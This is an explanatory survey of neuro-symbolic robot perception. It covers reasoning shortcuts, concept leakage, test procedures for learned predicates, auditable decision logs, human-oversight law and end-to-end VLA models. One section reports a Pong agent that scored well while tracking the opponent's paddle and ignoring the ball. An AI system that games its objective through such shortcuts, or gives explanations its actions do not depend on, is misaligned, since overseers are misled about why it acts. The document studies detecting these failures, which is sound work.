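BDD-OIA is a set of real dashcam images labeled for four actions (go forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and 21 concepts. About 16,000 of the images are for training. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) reports what DeepProbLog learned from the dataset under different kinds of training, using F1 scores from 0 to 100.

| Training | Actions | Concepts |
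|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a penalty for using few concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Without concept labels, the system chose actions fairly well from poor concepts. For some actions, it assigned the same combination of concepts to every true situation. But shortcuts don't explain all the errors, since a network trained directly on the concepts reached only about 60. The 21-point gap between the first and third rows is a better estimate of the effect of the missing labels. Some concept labels were also wrong, especially those for turning left, which made learning harder and may have lowered the scores.

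The effect of changing the rules is hard to test with real images, so Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA, a set of computer-generated traffic scenes with the same concepts, as part of their benchmark suite, *rsbench*. They trained each system under ordinary traffic rules, then tested it under rules for an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. F1 scores here run from 0 to 1.

| System | Actions, ordinary rules | Concepts | Actions, ambulance rules |
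|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

A *concept bottleneck model* scores named concepts, then computes the answer from them with a learned layer instead of fixed rules. This one had concept labels for about 700 examples, which probably explains its better concepts. Its actions were poor even under the ordinary rules, and the researchers think its final layer was too simple for the task.

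Wrong concepts would explain the drop under the ambulance rules, but concept scores don't predict its size very well. Another network in the study, built on the pre-trained model CLIP, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81 even though its concepts scored 0.43. The researchers had to extract those concepts from the network's internal activity, which adds noise, so the 0.43 may understate what the network had learned.

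The gap can be far larger on artificial tasks. In one rsbench task, DeepProbLog learned to add pairs of handwritten digits from a limited set of sums. It scored 0.94 on the sums but 0.06 on the digits, and used only about half of the ten digits.

### Remedies compared

The table applies the main remedies to the car. "Mappings left" includes the intended one and assumes that all four situations occur in training.

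| Remedy | What it costs | Mappings left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 27 |
| Both concepts labelled in one situation | A few concept labels | 9 |
| Both concepts labelled in all situations | Many concept labels | 1 |
| Reconstructing the image from the concepts | A second network, hard to train on real scenes | 6 |
| A second task, the ambulance rule | New answer labels | 4 |
| Separate processing of each concept | A reliable object detector | 1 |
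| BEARS | Several networks instead of one | 27, with low confidence |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. On BDD-OIA, they raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by about 3. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the others. If that is too expensive, the labels should go first to pairs of concepts that would be dangerous to confuse, such as pedestrians and red lights, rather than pairs whose confusion may never matter, such as bins and traffic cones.

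*Prototypes* need fewer labels. The designer chooses a few typical examples of each concept, and the network classifies new images by their similarity to these examples. In theory this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling, but only if the images of each concept form a distinct cluster.

Processing each object separately worked very well in two small experiments in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Among runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 83% to 100% learned a shortcut without separate processing, depending on the task and method, and none did with it. But when the training set included only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, separate processing no longer helped, and all three methods had concept scores below 1 out of 100. In a street or kitchen, the designer also has to rely on a detector to separate the objects, which makes its own mistakes.

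Training on several tasks that share concepts can work almost as well as training on labels. In the same study, three methods trained only on sums scored about 0 on the digits themselves. Training on sums and products together raised the scores to between 98 and 99.8. But the second task has to separate the concepts that the first leaves confused. Marconato and colleagues show that training on both the sum of two digits and which digit is larger can still leave a shortcut.

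The easiest option is probably to add rules, but a wrong rule can do damage. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, therefore give the experts' rules weights instead of making them hard. They prove that small errors in weighted rules have a limited effect on the probabilities, while one wrong hard rule can exclude a situation that really occurs. In experiments that included a six-concept version of BDD-OIA, the extra rules helped only when they resolved an ambiguity that the labels had left. Their analysis also shows that the weighted rules stop favouring one reading over another once the network assigns probability 1 to a reading that fits the labels, so the rules have to take effect early in training.

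### Lowering confidence with BEARS

If a team can't remove a shortcut, it can at least try to make the network uncertain about the concepts involved. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the term "confusion set" for the readings that fit the labels equally well. Ordinary networks settle on one of these readings without evidence for it, whereas the paper's ideal network spreads its probability evenly over the set.

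Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, train several networks in turn. Each has to fit the answer labels, and training rewards it for predicting different concepts from those the earlier networks predict. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. The system averages the networks' outputs, so its confidence is low for these two concepts, on which the networks disagree. They agree on green lights, which the labels determine.

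The average has to be over whole combinations of concepts. Suppose only a pedestrian is present, and one network outputs "pedestrian only" while the other outputs "red light only". The average gives each combination a probability of 0.5, and both require a stop. If the system instead kept a separate score of 0.5 for each concept and treated the two as independent, "neither" would get a probability of 0.25, and the probability that the car had to stop would be only 0.75. A robot that uses the belief formula from earlier would make this mistake if it combined the networks' beliefs first, so it should apply the formula to each network's beliefs and then combine the results.

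On BDD-OIA, BEARS lowered the calibration error for all concepts together from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still large. It did much better on smaller groups of concepts, sorted by the actions they affect. For the concepts behind "forward" and "stop", the error fell from 0.75 to 0.14.

The lower confidence also shows where new labels would help most. In a task with coloured shapes, the researchers asked for labels on the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. When objects were chosen at random, or by the confidence of an ordinary network, accuracy levelled off at about 75%. BEARS trains several networks, usually 5 to 10, and training time grows in proportion to their number. A newer method, NeSyDM, trains a single network that can represent links between concepts, and according to the 2026 survey it matches or improves on BEARS in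 calibration.

### Concept leakage

A score can be accurate for the concept it is named after and still carry information about something else. This is *concept leakage*, a known problem in concept bottleneck models. Suppose such a model scores "red light" at 0.90 when the light is red and the road is clear, and at 0.99 when the light is red and a pedestrian is present. Both scores correctly indicate a red light, but the final layer can learn to treat any score above 0.95 as a sign of a pedestrian.

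A predicate that has learned a shortcut is wrong about its own concept in at least one situation. Comparing it with concept labels will reveal the error if the test includes that situation. A predicate with leakage can match the labels perfectly. One system can have both problems.

Fixed rules leave less room for leakage because they can't learn to decode extra information from the exact scores, but they don't prevent it. Suppose drivers in the training data also stopped for ambulances, and the designer provided no predicate for ambulances. Training on the label "stop" then raises the scores of the predicates that are available. If the network gives "red light" and "pedestrian" 0.4 each when it sees an ambulance, the rule gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, and the car stops correctly. Neither score passes 0.5, so a test that rounds each score to true or false finds no mistake.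 But both scores now partly mean "ambulance", and a robot that treated them as probabilities would see a 40% chance of a pedestrian who wasn't there. The best remedy here is to add the missing predicate.

To look for leakage, a tester can take images in which the light is red and check whether the red-light score predicts the presence of a pedestrian. If it does, the score contains extra information, but the cause may be harmless. For example, a crowd may partly hide the light and lower the network's confidence. A quicker test is to round all scores to 0 or 1 and check whether the final answers get worse. Rounding also removes genuine uncertainty, so worse answers are only a hint of leakage.

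### A test procedure

Suppose a kitchen robot must freeze if it is holding a knife or if a person is within reach. It learned both predicates from photographs that people had labelled only "freeze" or "continue". The rule has the same form as the one for the car, so the same 26 shortcuts are possible. Four tests, ordered from easiest to hardest for the network, would expose most problems.

**Held-out concept labels.** People label both predicates in images not used in training, preferably from different days. The test set should contain equal numbers of all four combinations of the two predicates. If a person is near without a knife in only 2% of ordinary frames, a network whose only errors are reporting a knife in those frames is still right about the knife 98% of the time, so an ordinary sample would hide the shortcut. If the network makes no errors on 100 independent images of each combination,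 its error rate for each is probably below about 3%.

The results should go into a table of true situations against predicted ones, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show which concepts the network confused. Bortolotti and colleagues also measure *concept collapse*, the share of possible combinations that the network never predicts. If it predicts only two of four possible combinations, the collapse is 0.5. A network that has swapped the names of two concepts still predicts all four, so its collapse is zero, but the swap is visible in the table. Renaming the concepts can fix a clean swap, but it can't separate concepts that the network has merged.

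If no concept labels are available, the team can train several networks from different random starts and compare their concepts. Disagreement is a strong sign of a shortcut, but networks that agree may all have learned the same one.

The tester can also change one attribute at a time. With the camera fixed, the tester photographs the gripper holding a knife, then again after replacing the knife with a spoon, and again after bringing a person into view. The score for holding(knife) should fall after the first change and stay the same after the second. The tester should record the raw scores, because leakage may move a score from 0.90 to 0.99 without changing the answer. Rendered scenes make it easy to change only one thing, but the final test still needs real photographs.

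**New backgrounds.** The tester retakes some of the images in other rooms and in different light. This tests for an ordinary shortcut, in which the network relies on something that happened to appear with the concept, such as a particular chopping board. More varied photographs with the same labels can fix that, but they may not fix a reasoning shortcut, which can persist even when the training data include every combination of concepts.

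**Reuse in a new rule.** This test puts the predicates, unchanged, into a new rule that requires different answers for the confused concepts. For example, a robot putting knives away may move with a knife in its gripper, but it must still freeze for a person. Under this rule, 23 of the 26 shortcuts would give a wrong answer in at least one situation. The other three recognise people correctly and misjudge the knife only in some situations where a person is near. A second rule that depends only on the knife, such as one that counts how often the robot picks one up, would expose those three as well.

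Predicates that come from a VLM need the same tests, although the theory doesn't cover them directly. Marconato and colleagues expect that training on huge numbers of captioned images helps a model separate simple concepts, but they cite evidence that such models still miss some basic ones. Networks trained through rules also need to be tested again after every retraining, because several mappings fit the labels equally well and which one the network learns can depend on its random starting weights.

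## Reading and correcting the agent's reasoning

Even if every predicate's name matches its meaning, a person who wants to know why the robot acted needs a record of the steps from the atoms to the action. The record must be complete enough for someone to reproduce the decision, and the robot must have used those steps to choose the action.

### What the log has to hold

An investigator should be able to rerun a decision from the log and get the same action. For that, the log needs the image, the raw scores and their provenance, the rules and thresholds in force at the time, and the actions the robot considered but rejected.

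Take the moment when the kitchen robot's finger sensor reads "empty". Suppose the robot acts on an atom only if its belief in that atom is at least 0.80. The log could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Atoms and sources | holding(cup): 0.60 from the camera, 0.14 after the finger sensor's reading. on(cup, table): 0.70 from the camera |
| Rule | holding(cup) and on(cup, table) can't both be true |
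| Conflict mass | 0.10 |
| Belief | On the table 0.67, in the gripper 0.05, neither 0.29 |
| Rejected: pick up the cup | Needs on(cup, table) at 0.80 |
| Rejected: carry the cup to the sink | Needs holding(cup) at 0.80 |
| Chosen action | Look at the table again |

Without the rejected actions, an investigator couldn't tell whether the robot held back from picking up the cup or never considered it.

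Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari (2026), in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI*, set out a similar record for a factory robot that fastens screws. The paper, from November 2026, describes a design and reports no experiment. Each fact in the robot's belief has a confidence and, in most cases, a source:

| Fact | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The screw has an M3 thread | VLM | 0.70 |
| The screw is 10 mm long | VLM | 0.65 |
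| The tool is a Phillips screwdriver | VLM | 0.82 |
| The hole has an M3 thread | Design files | 1.00 |
| The hole is in an aluminium alloy, Al6061 | Knowledge base | 1.00 |

Before the robot acts, the planner queries the knowledge base and retrieves the facts that the screw fits the hole, the job needs a Phillips screwdriver, and the torque must not exceed 0.6 newton metres. It then produces a five-step plan: pick up the screw, align it, insert it, tighten it and verify the torque. If the torque rises too steeply during tightening, the screw has probably gone in at an angle, so the robot reverses and tries again.

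The torque limit is easy to trace because it comes from a table that lists limits by thread and material, and the record has a source for both. The answer that the screw fits is harder to assess because it depends on the VLM's reading of the thread, which has a confidence of only 0.70, but the planner receives only "true". Wickramarachchi and colleagues intend the planner to hold back when a fact has low confidence, though their example doesn't give a threshold.

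An investigator couldn't trace the choice of screwdriver, because the rule applies to screws with a Phillips head and the example has no entry for the screw's head. They would see the right answer but couldn't derive it.

A confidence of 1.00 means that the system treats the database as correct. If someone had loaded the files for the wrong product, the entry would still be 1.00.

Version numbers also matter because, in this design, the system can lower the torque limit from 0.60 to 0.55 after repeated failures if an expert approves the change. Someone who compared an old log with the new table would wrongly conclude that the robot had exceeded its limit.

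### Asking why

*Combining Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning with Data-driven Learning for Scene Understanding* (Mota, 2020) describes a system that answers questions about a Baxter robot's plans for rearranging blocks and toys. Its rules are written in answer set programming, so a program can search them for those relevant to a question.

Suppose the robot has to move the red block, but the blue block is on top of it. When a person asks why the robot picked up the blue block, the program finds the answer in three steps:

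1. It lists the actions that came later in the plan, such as picking up the red block.
2. It looks for rules that would have forbidden any of those actions at the time. One rule forbids picking up an object that is below another.
3. It checks whether the forbidding condition was true before the action and no longer true afterwards. If so, it gives that condition as the reason.

The robot's answer is that it needed the red block, which was underneath the blue one.

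To explain why the robot didn't take an action, the program looks for a rule that forbade it. The robot wouldn't put a toy pig on a tennis ball, for example, because the ball has an irregular surface. To explain a belief, the program works backwards through the rules until it reaches an observation.

These explanations leave out information that an investigator needs. If a person asks why the robot believed that the red block was below the blue one, it replies that it observed this at step zero. The system turns high-probability observations into plain facts, so it would give the same reply if the observation were wrong. Its recognition of spatial relations was wrong about 15% of the time, so the reply should include the observation's probability score and the image.

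An answer can also be true but misleading. The robot explained that it hadn't put the orange block on the blue block because the blue block was small. Someone who heard only this answer would expect the robot to refuse to put a tennis ball on the same blue block, but it did so when a person told it to. The rule against small bases is only a default, which the planner sets aside when it can't reach the goal otherwise.

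Mota tested the system on 800 questions about 200 plans for real scenes and compared the atoms in each answer with those in an expected answer. When the robot used all the rules it had learned, precision and recall were both between about 95% and 100% for every type of question. So the program finds the right parts of the record, but the test didn't measure whether a person could use the answers to spot a mistake.

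The interface in *HARMONIC* (Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues, 2025) displays a robot's task list, the objects it has detected and a complete transcript of its reasoning. A person has to find the line that matters in the transcript, whereas with a short answer they rely on the program to have picked the right one.

### Asking what would have changed the decision

A "why" answer doesn't always reveal what would have led to a different action, because several rules may forbid the same thing. The kitchen log allows a direct calculation. Let h be the probability of holding(cup) and t the probability of on(cup, table), both before the rule. After the program removes the forbidden state and rescales the rest, the beliefs are:

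- on the table: t(1 − h)/(1 − ht)
- in the gripper: h(1 − t)/(1 − ht)

With h at 0.14 and t at 0.70, the robot's belief that the cup is on the table is 0.67, below the 0.80 it needs to reach for the cup. The log shows two conflicting atoms, but only the low value of t kept the robot from reaching. Raising t to 0.83 would have been enough, while lowering h to zero would have raised the belief only to 0.70.

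The finger sensor did matter for the other rejected action, carrying the cup to the sink. If the sensor had read "holding", the belief that the cup was in the gripper would have been 0.80, just high enough to allow the action.

### Correcting a belief or a rule

A person who finds a mistake in the record can correct it and see whether the robot's behaviour changes to match. They need to know whether a belief or a rule was wrong, because correcting a belief fixes one decision, while correcting a rule affects every later decision that uses it.

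In *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation*, Park, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2025) of the University of Edinburgh tested how much an explanation helps with this. They built a program that learns to distinguish types of toy truck in computer-generated images. At the start, the program doesn't know which types exist and often misidentifies the trucks' parts. After each wrong answer, a teacher names the right type and asks the program why it chose the wrong one.

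Suppose the learner called a truck a dump truck because it thought one part was a dumper. The teacher's correction depends on what went wrong:

- If the part isn't a dumper, the teacher points this out, and the learner stores the part as a counterexample.
- If the part is a dumper but the correct type of truck has one too, the teacher confirms the part and supplies a rule that does separate the two types, such as a difference between their cabins.
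- If the learner can't give a reason, the teacher states a general rule, such as that missile trucks have rocket launchers and dump trucks have dumpers.

Park and colleagues compared this learner with two simpler ones. One received only the truck's correct type after each mistake, and the other also received general rules but never explained itself. Each learner saw 30 series of 120 trucks, and the researchers counted its mistakes.

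The learner that explained itself made the fewest mistakes on four types of truck that differed only in their load, and the learner that was told only the correct types made the most. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.000001).

A harder test had five types, which differed in both load and cabin. In this test, the benefit of explanations depended on how well the learner recognised parts at the start. The table compares the learner that explained itself with the one that received only types and rules. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

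| Accuracy on parts at the start | p-value |
|---|---|
| 74.8% | 0.015 |
| 88.9% | 0.005 |
| 98.2% | 0.187 |

When the learner already recognised nearly every part, there was little left to correct. At the lowest recognition accuracy, the learner did worse with rules but no explanations than with no rules, probably because it applied the rules to parts it had misidentified. With explanations added, it did slightly better than with no rules.

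The teachers in these experiments were programs that always gave the right correction. A person might misjudge which part the learner meant, or get tired of answering. The p-values don't measure the size of the gains, which the paper shows as curves.

### A misaligned strategy in Pong

Reading an agent's reasons can also reveal a problem that good results hide. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents called SCoBots to play nine Atari video games. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. It then computes relations, such as the distance between two objects, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those relations. SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary neural networks on all nine games.

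In Pong, the player has to return a ball past the opponent's paddle. The SCoBot played well, but its decision tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's built-in opponent always follows the ball with a slight delay, so the height of its paddle correlated with the height of the ball at over 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle's position a more reliable signal.

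To check this, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The scores of the SCoBot and the ordinary networks all fell to the level of random play. The standard explanations for the ordinary networks had not revealed the problem. Heat maps of the important parts of the screen highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which could play whether the opponent was visible or not. This correction is reliable because an agent can't depend on an object it never receives.

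Hiding the opponent exposed the same weakness in the networks whose reasoning people couldn't read, so the test didn't require readable concepts. But the decision tree gave the researchers a reason to try it. A kitchen has far too many objects to hide each one in turn, so testers would need some clue about where to start.

Pong is also an easier case than a kitchen. The SCoBots got object positions from the game's memory, not from an image model. When the researchers simulated an imperfect detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, neural-network versions of the agents did noticeably worse on only one of the nine games.

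Training first produces a small neural network, which a second program converts into the decision tree. When the tree plays the game, it is an exact account of how the agent chooses, but if the network played and the tree only explained it, the two could disagree. The same risk applies to any system that uses a separate model to explain its choices.

### Testing whether the action depends on the record

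A record explains an action only if the action depends on it. The truck learner illustrates how this can fail, because its answer combines a score for the whole truck with scores for the parts. Take a simplified case with two types, in which every dump truck has a dumper and no missile truck does:

| | Weak score for the whole truck | Strong score for the whole truck |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of "dump truck" from the whole truck | 1.5 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
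| Odds of "dumper" from the part | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Combined odds of "dump truck" | 13.5 to 1 | 171 to 1 |
| Combined odds after someone reverses the part score | 1 to 6 | About 2 to 1 |

Reversing the part score changes the answer in the first column but not in the second, where the learner still answers "dump truck". The dumper therefore did not determine the second answer. The explanation wouldn't show this, because Park and colleagues leave out the whole-truck score. They reason that "it looked like a dump truck" gives the teacher nothing to correct.

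A policy that receives raw camera images as well as atoms has a much wider bypass of this kind. It could log a nearby person as the reason it stopped when it had reacted to something else in the image. Delfosse and colleagues mention an earlier type of agent with an optional layer that passes extra, unnamed information to the part that selects actions. They left that layer out of SCoBots to keep the agents understandable.

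A tester can look for a bypass by editing atoms:

1. Save everything the policy received for one decision, and fix any random choices.
2. Work out from the rules what the robot should do if one atom were different.
3. Change that atom, along with any others that the rules tie to it, and rerun the decision.
4. Compare the new action with the prediction.

For example, if the tester sets holding(cup) to true, they also have to set on(cup, table) to false, or the edited state will break the rules. The second step is necessary because an unchanged action doesn't always indicate a bypass. Suppose a robot freezes when there is a knife in its gripper or a person within reach. If both are present and the tester deletes only the knife, the robot should stay frozen.

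The opposite test keeps the atoms fixed and changes the image. The tester finds two images with the same atoms but different backgrounds and swaps them. If the robot chooses a different action, it is using information that isn't in the log. The robot legitimately needs some of that information, such as the cup's exact position for grasping, so the test should compare the chosen action and its object, not the precise movement.

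Edited atoms can contradict the image, and a policy that receives both may react in ways it never would in practice. Some tests should therefore change the scene itself, as the Pong researchers did when they hid the opponent.

A classical planner that receives only atoms can plan only from those atoms. But the controller that carries out the plan may be a learned policy with its own access to the camera images, so the arm could pick up the bowl even when the planner outputs pick(cup). One way to test this is to keep the scene the same, change the command from pick(cup) to pick(bowl), and check whether the arm switches from the cup to the bowl.

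These tests show only that the action depends on the atoms. If a predicate has learned a reasoning shortcut, the robot can act on an atom whose name doesn't match what the predicate detects.

### A failure record with no measured effect

Wang, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair*, present a detailed record that didn't influence the corrections in one of its main tests. Their system, Onto-EV-WM, published in August 2026, records failures of simulated robot tasks. If a mug should be to the right of a desk caddy and isn't, the record contains:

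- the missing relation and its objects, right_of(mug_1, caddy_1)
- how far the scene was from meeting the condition, where the task defines a measure
- the type of failure and the type of correction assigned to it
- whether a controller moved the robot or the program changed the simulation directly
- whether a final check found that the task had succeeded.

This is more useful to an engineer than a single score for the whole attempt. The test used 2,000 short segments of recorded demonstrations, of which 1,739 succeeded when replayed. The system then corrected 142 of the 261 failures, which raised the success rate from 87% to 94%.

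But one fixed, learned component proposed every correction, and the record only labelled the failures, so deleting the labels would presumably have left all 142 corrections unchanged. The corrections were also made by writing new positions directly into the simulation, so a real robot might not have been able to carry them out.

In a maze task, the recorded facts helped to choose between plans. Success was 94% over 50 trials both with and without the ontology layer, but the average final distance from the goal state was 0.61 with the layer and 0.91 without it. On a set of 10,030 tasks, the full system succeeded 85% of the time, and a baseline without an ontology succeeded 62% of the time. Wang and colleagues treat this as a comparison of whole systems, and they didn't measure the ontology's separate contribution or how useful the records are for an audit.

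### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Studies with people give mixed results. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) gave non-experts different explanations of why a household robot had failed at a pick-and-place task. Explanations that covered both the circumstances of the failure and the robot's earlier actions helped them most in identifying the problem and a solution. But the participants already knew that something had gone wrong, so the study did not test whether people would notice an error themselves.

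In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

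A robot's log can contain hundreds of atoms per frame, so overload is at least as likely in robotics as with apartment prices, though the two settings are very different. An interface should probably show the few atoms that would have changed the decision first and make the rest available on request.

In a direct test, researchers would show people recordings of a robot, some with planted perception errors, and give only half of the participants the log. They would need to count false alarms as well as errors caught, because a log that made people suspicious of everything would also lead them to catch more errors.

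### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must support monitoring once the system is on the market and help identify situations in which it may pose a risk. The article doesn't mention reasons, rules or confidence scores. Its only list of minimum log contents applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd.

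Article 14 requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A log of readable atoms could help with the first two, but neither article requires a symbolic design.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

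Many robots are legally machinery. Under a 2026 amendment, most of the high-risk rules will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements that reflect those rules to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The testing company Intertek notes that the regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027.

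A log that meets the rules may still not explain an accident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many serious failures because these come from unclear roles or from nobody exercising oversight. So if the kitchen robot asks a person whether the cup is on the table, the log should also record who was asked, what they could see, and how they answered.

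## Comparison with end-to-end models

An end-to-end model outputs motor commands but no logical atoms, so a rule check has no input. The robot can, however, learn skills that nobody has described in predicates. The choice between the two designs depends partly on how good those skills now are and partly on how much an engineer can learn about the network by other means.

### How a vision-language-action model works

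Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from the company Physical Intelligence. It controls a robot in a loop:

1. An encoder compresses recent images from several cameras into a fixed quantity of numerical data.
2. A VLM with 4 billion parameters combines this with the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt, such as "put the cup in the sink".
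3. A smaller network, the *action expert*, reads the VLM's internal activity and produces an *action chunk*, a short series of future motor commands. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in steps until they form a plausible movement.
4. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, takes new images and starts again.

Training adjusts the network to make recorded robot actions as probable as possible. If o stands for the recent observations, C for the prompt and a for the next chunk of actions, the goal is to maximise the average of

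log π(a | o, C)

over the recordings, where π is the probability that the network gives to the actions. Nothing in this formula refers to an atom or a rule.

Many of the recordings show clumsy or failed attempts, and a network that imitated them all equally would perform badly. Ai and colleagues therefore add labels to the prompt that give each attempt's speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the prompt can specify a fast attempt of the highest quality.

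### What the strongest models can do

π0.7 can operate an espresso machine, fold laundry, take out a bin bag and peel vegetables without extra training for each task. It also folded a T-shirt using a robot that had no laundry in its training data. It did this about as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts at controlling the same robot remotely.

Google DeepMind released a newer VLA on 10 November 2026, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks. Depending on the type of task, its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than that of the previous model, in relative terms. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures for three of the tasks:

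| Task | Previous model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

These are probably among the largest gains, but a kitchen robot that failed with one in four hanging cups would still need someone nearby.

The model also ran on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese report. If the 96% applied to single brackets rather than whole containers, a container of ten would be entirely correct only about 66% of the time.

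In this job, the VLA moved the arms and hands while a second model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the workflow. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents an earlier version of the second model as an advance in understanding video, using tools and coordinating several robots. The division of work resembles the one between a symbolic planner and a controller, except that both parts are learned and no rules connect them.

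Progress is uneven across skills. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced that DeepMind's July 2026 release added control of a robot's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on the blog of the software company Labellerr, lists success rates for a robot with five-fingered hands: 92% at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% at screwing one in and 40% at sealing a plastic bag. A two-armed robot with simple grippers had an 89.6% success rate on precise insertion tasks.

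### The case for learning the whole task

The clearest advantage of end-to-end models is that nobody has to decide in advance which concepts the robot will need. A designer could define folded(shirt), but a robot also needs to know where to grip the cloth and how tightly to pull it. Ai and colleagues point out that the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to put into words. Even "open the fridge door" leaves out how the hand should grasp the handle. They address this by giving the VLA a *subgoal image*, a generated picture of how the scene should look a few moments later.

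VLAs also improve without anyone rewriting a vocabulary. Physical Intelligence announced π0.5 in April 2025 and π*0.6, which also learns from its own attempts, that November. On the company's website, a customer that packs online orders and had found earlier automation too rigid for its mix of items and soft packaging reports that each new generation of the model was clearly faster and more reliable. A testimonial on a supplier's website is weak evidence, but DeepMind's test results support the same conclusion.

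End-to-end models still require human work. People divided the recordings for π0.7 into segments, described each segment in words, graded the attempts and marked mistakes. But an annotator can write "pick up the mitten" without first checking that "mitten" has a definition consistent with 200 rules.

Explicit rules can still be more accurate for narrow judgements. NEUPRO, for example, was more accurate than black-box classifiers trained on the same tasks. But a VLA has to do much more than judge whether a scene is safe. It also has to carry out physical tasks such as folding a shirt, which a knowledge base can't do.

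### ViPlan: planning directly or through predicates

ViPlan, a planning benchmark by Merler and colleagues, compares two ways of using the same VLM. In the first, the VLM receives the image, the goal and a list of possible actions, and chooses what to do. In the second, the VLM answers yes-or-no questions about predicates, and a classical planner plans the actions. Both methods get a new image after every action and can replan. The benchmark doesn't test VLAs, because the simulator carries out each chosen action.

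Each of the two settings has 75 tasks. One involves stacking coloured blocks that are all in view. The other is a simulated household with a mobile robot, where much of the scene is out of sight at any moment. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five VLMs and four variants of each method.

| | Blocks: simple | Medium | Hard | All | Household: simple | Medium | Hard | All |
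|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM plans directly | 22 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 58 | 27 | 18 | 34 |
| VLM fills in predicates | 67 | 47 | 24 | 46 | 11 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

In the block tasks, a plan depends on exactly where each block is, and the stronger VLMs judged "on", "left of" and "right of" almost perfectly. The planner then kept track of the long series of moves, which the VLMs were bad at. VLMs that planned directly often chose impossible moves repeatedly.

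In the household, even the strongest VLMs were right less than 90% of the time about predicates such as "next to", "open" and "reachable". One task can require up to 120 of these answers. If each were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, all 120 would be right in only 30% of such tasks. If the VLM wrongly classifies the cupboard as out of reach, the planner may find no plan, while the opposite error makes the robot keep attempting an action that can't work.

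The VLMs that planned directly could partly avoid this problem by relying on general knowledge of households. Merler and colleagues repeated the tests on one VLM with blank images. Its success rate fell from 16% to 4% with the blocks but stayed at 24% in the household, so the images made no measurable difference to its household planning. The prompt described the objects out of view in words, which helps to explain how the VLM could manage without the images.

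The household result is weak evidence for trusting direct planning in a real kitchen, because the simulator rejects impossible actions without harm. A VLM can guess and try again there, which a real robot often can't do safely. The result is still a serious problem for the symbolic design, because it shows how quickly small perception errors add up when a planner treats each answer as a fact. But RoVLaP, which keeps the scores as probabilities, beat direct planning in another simulated household.

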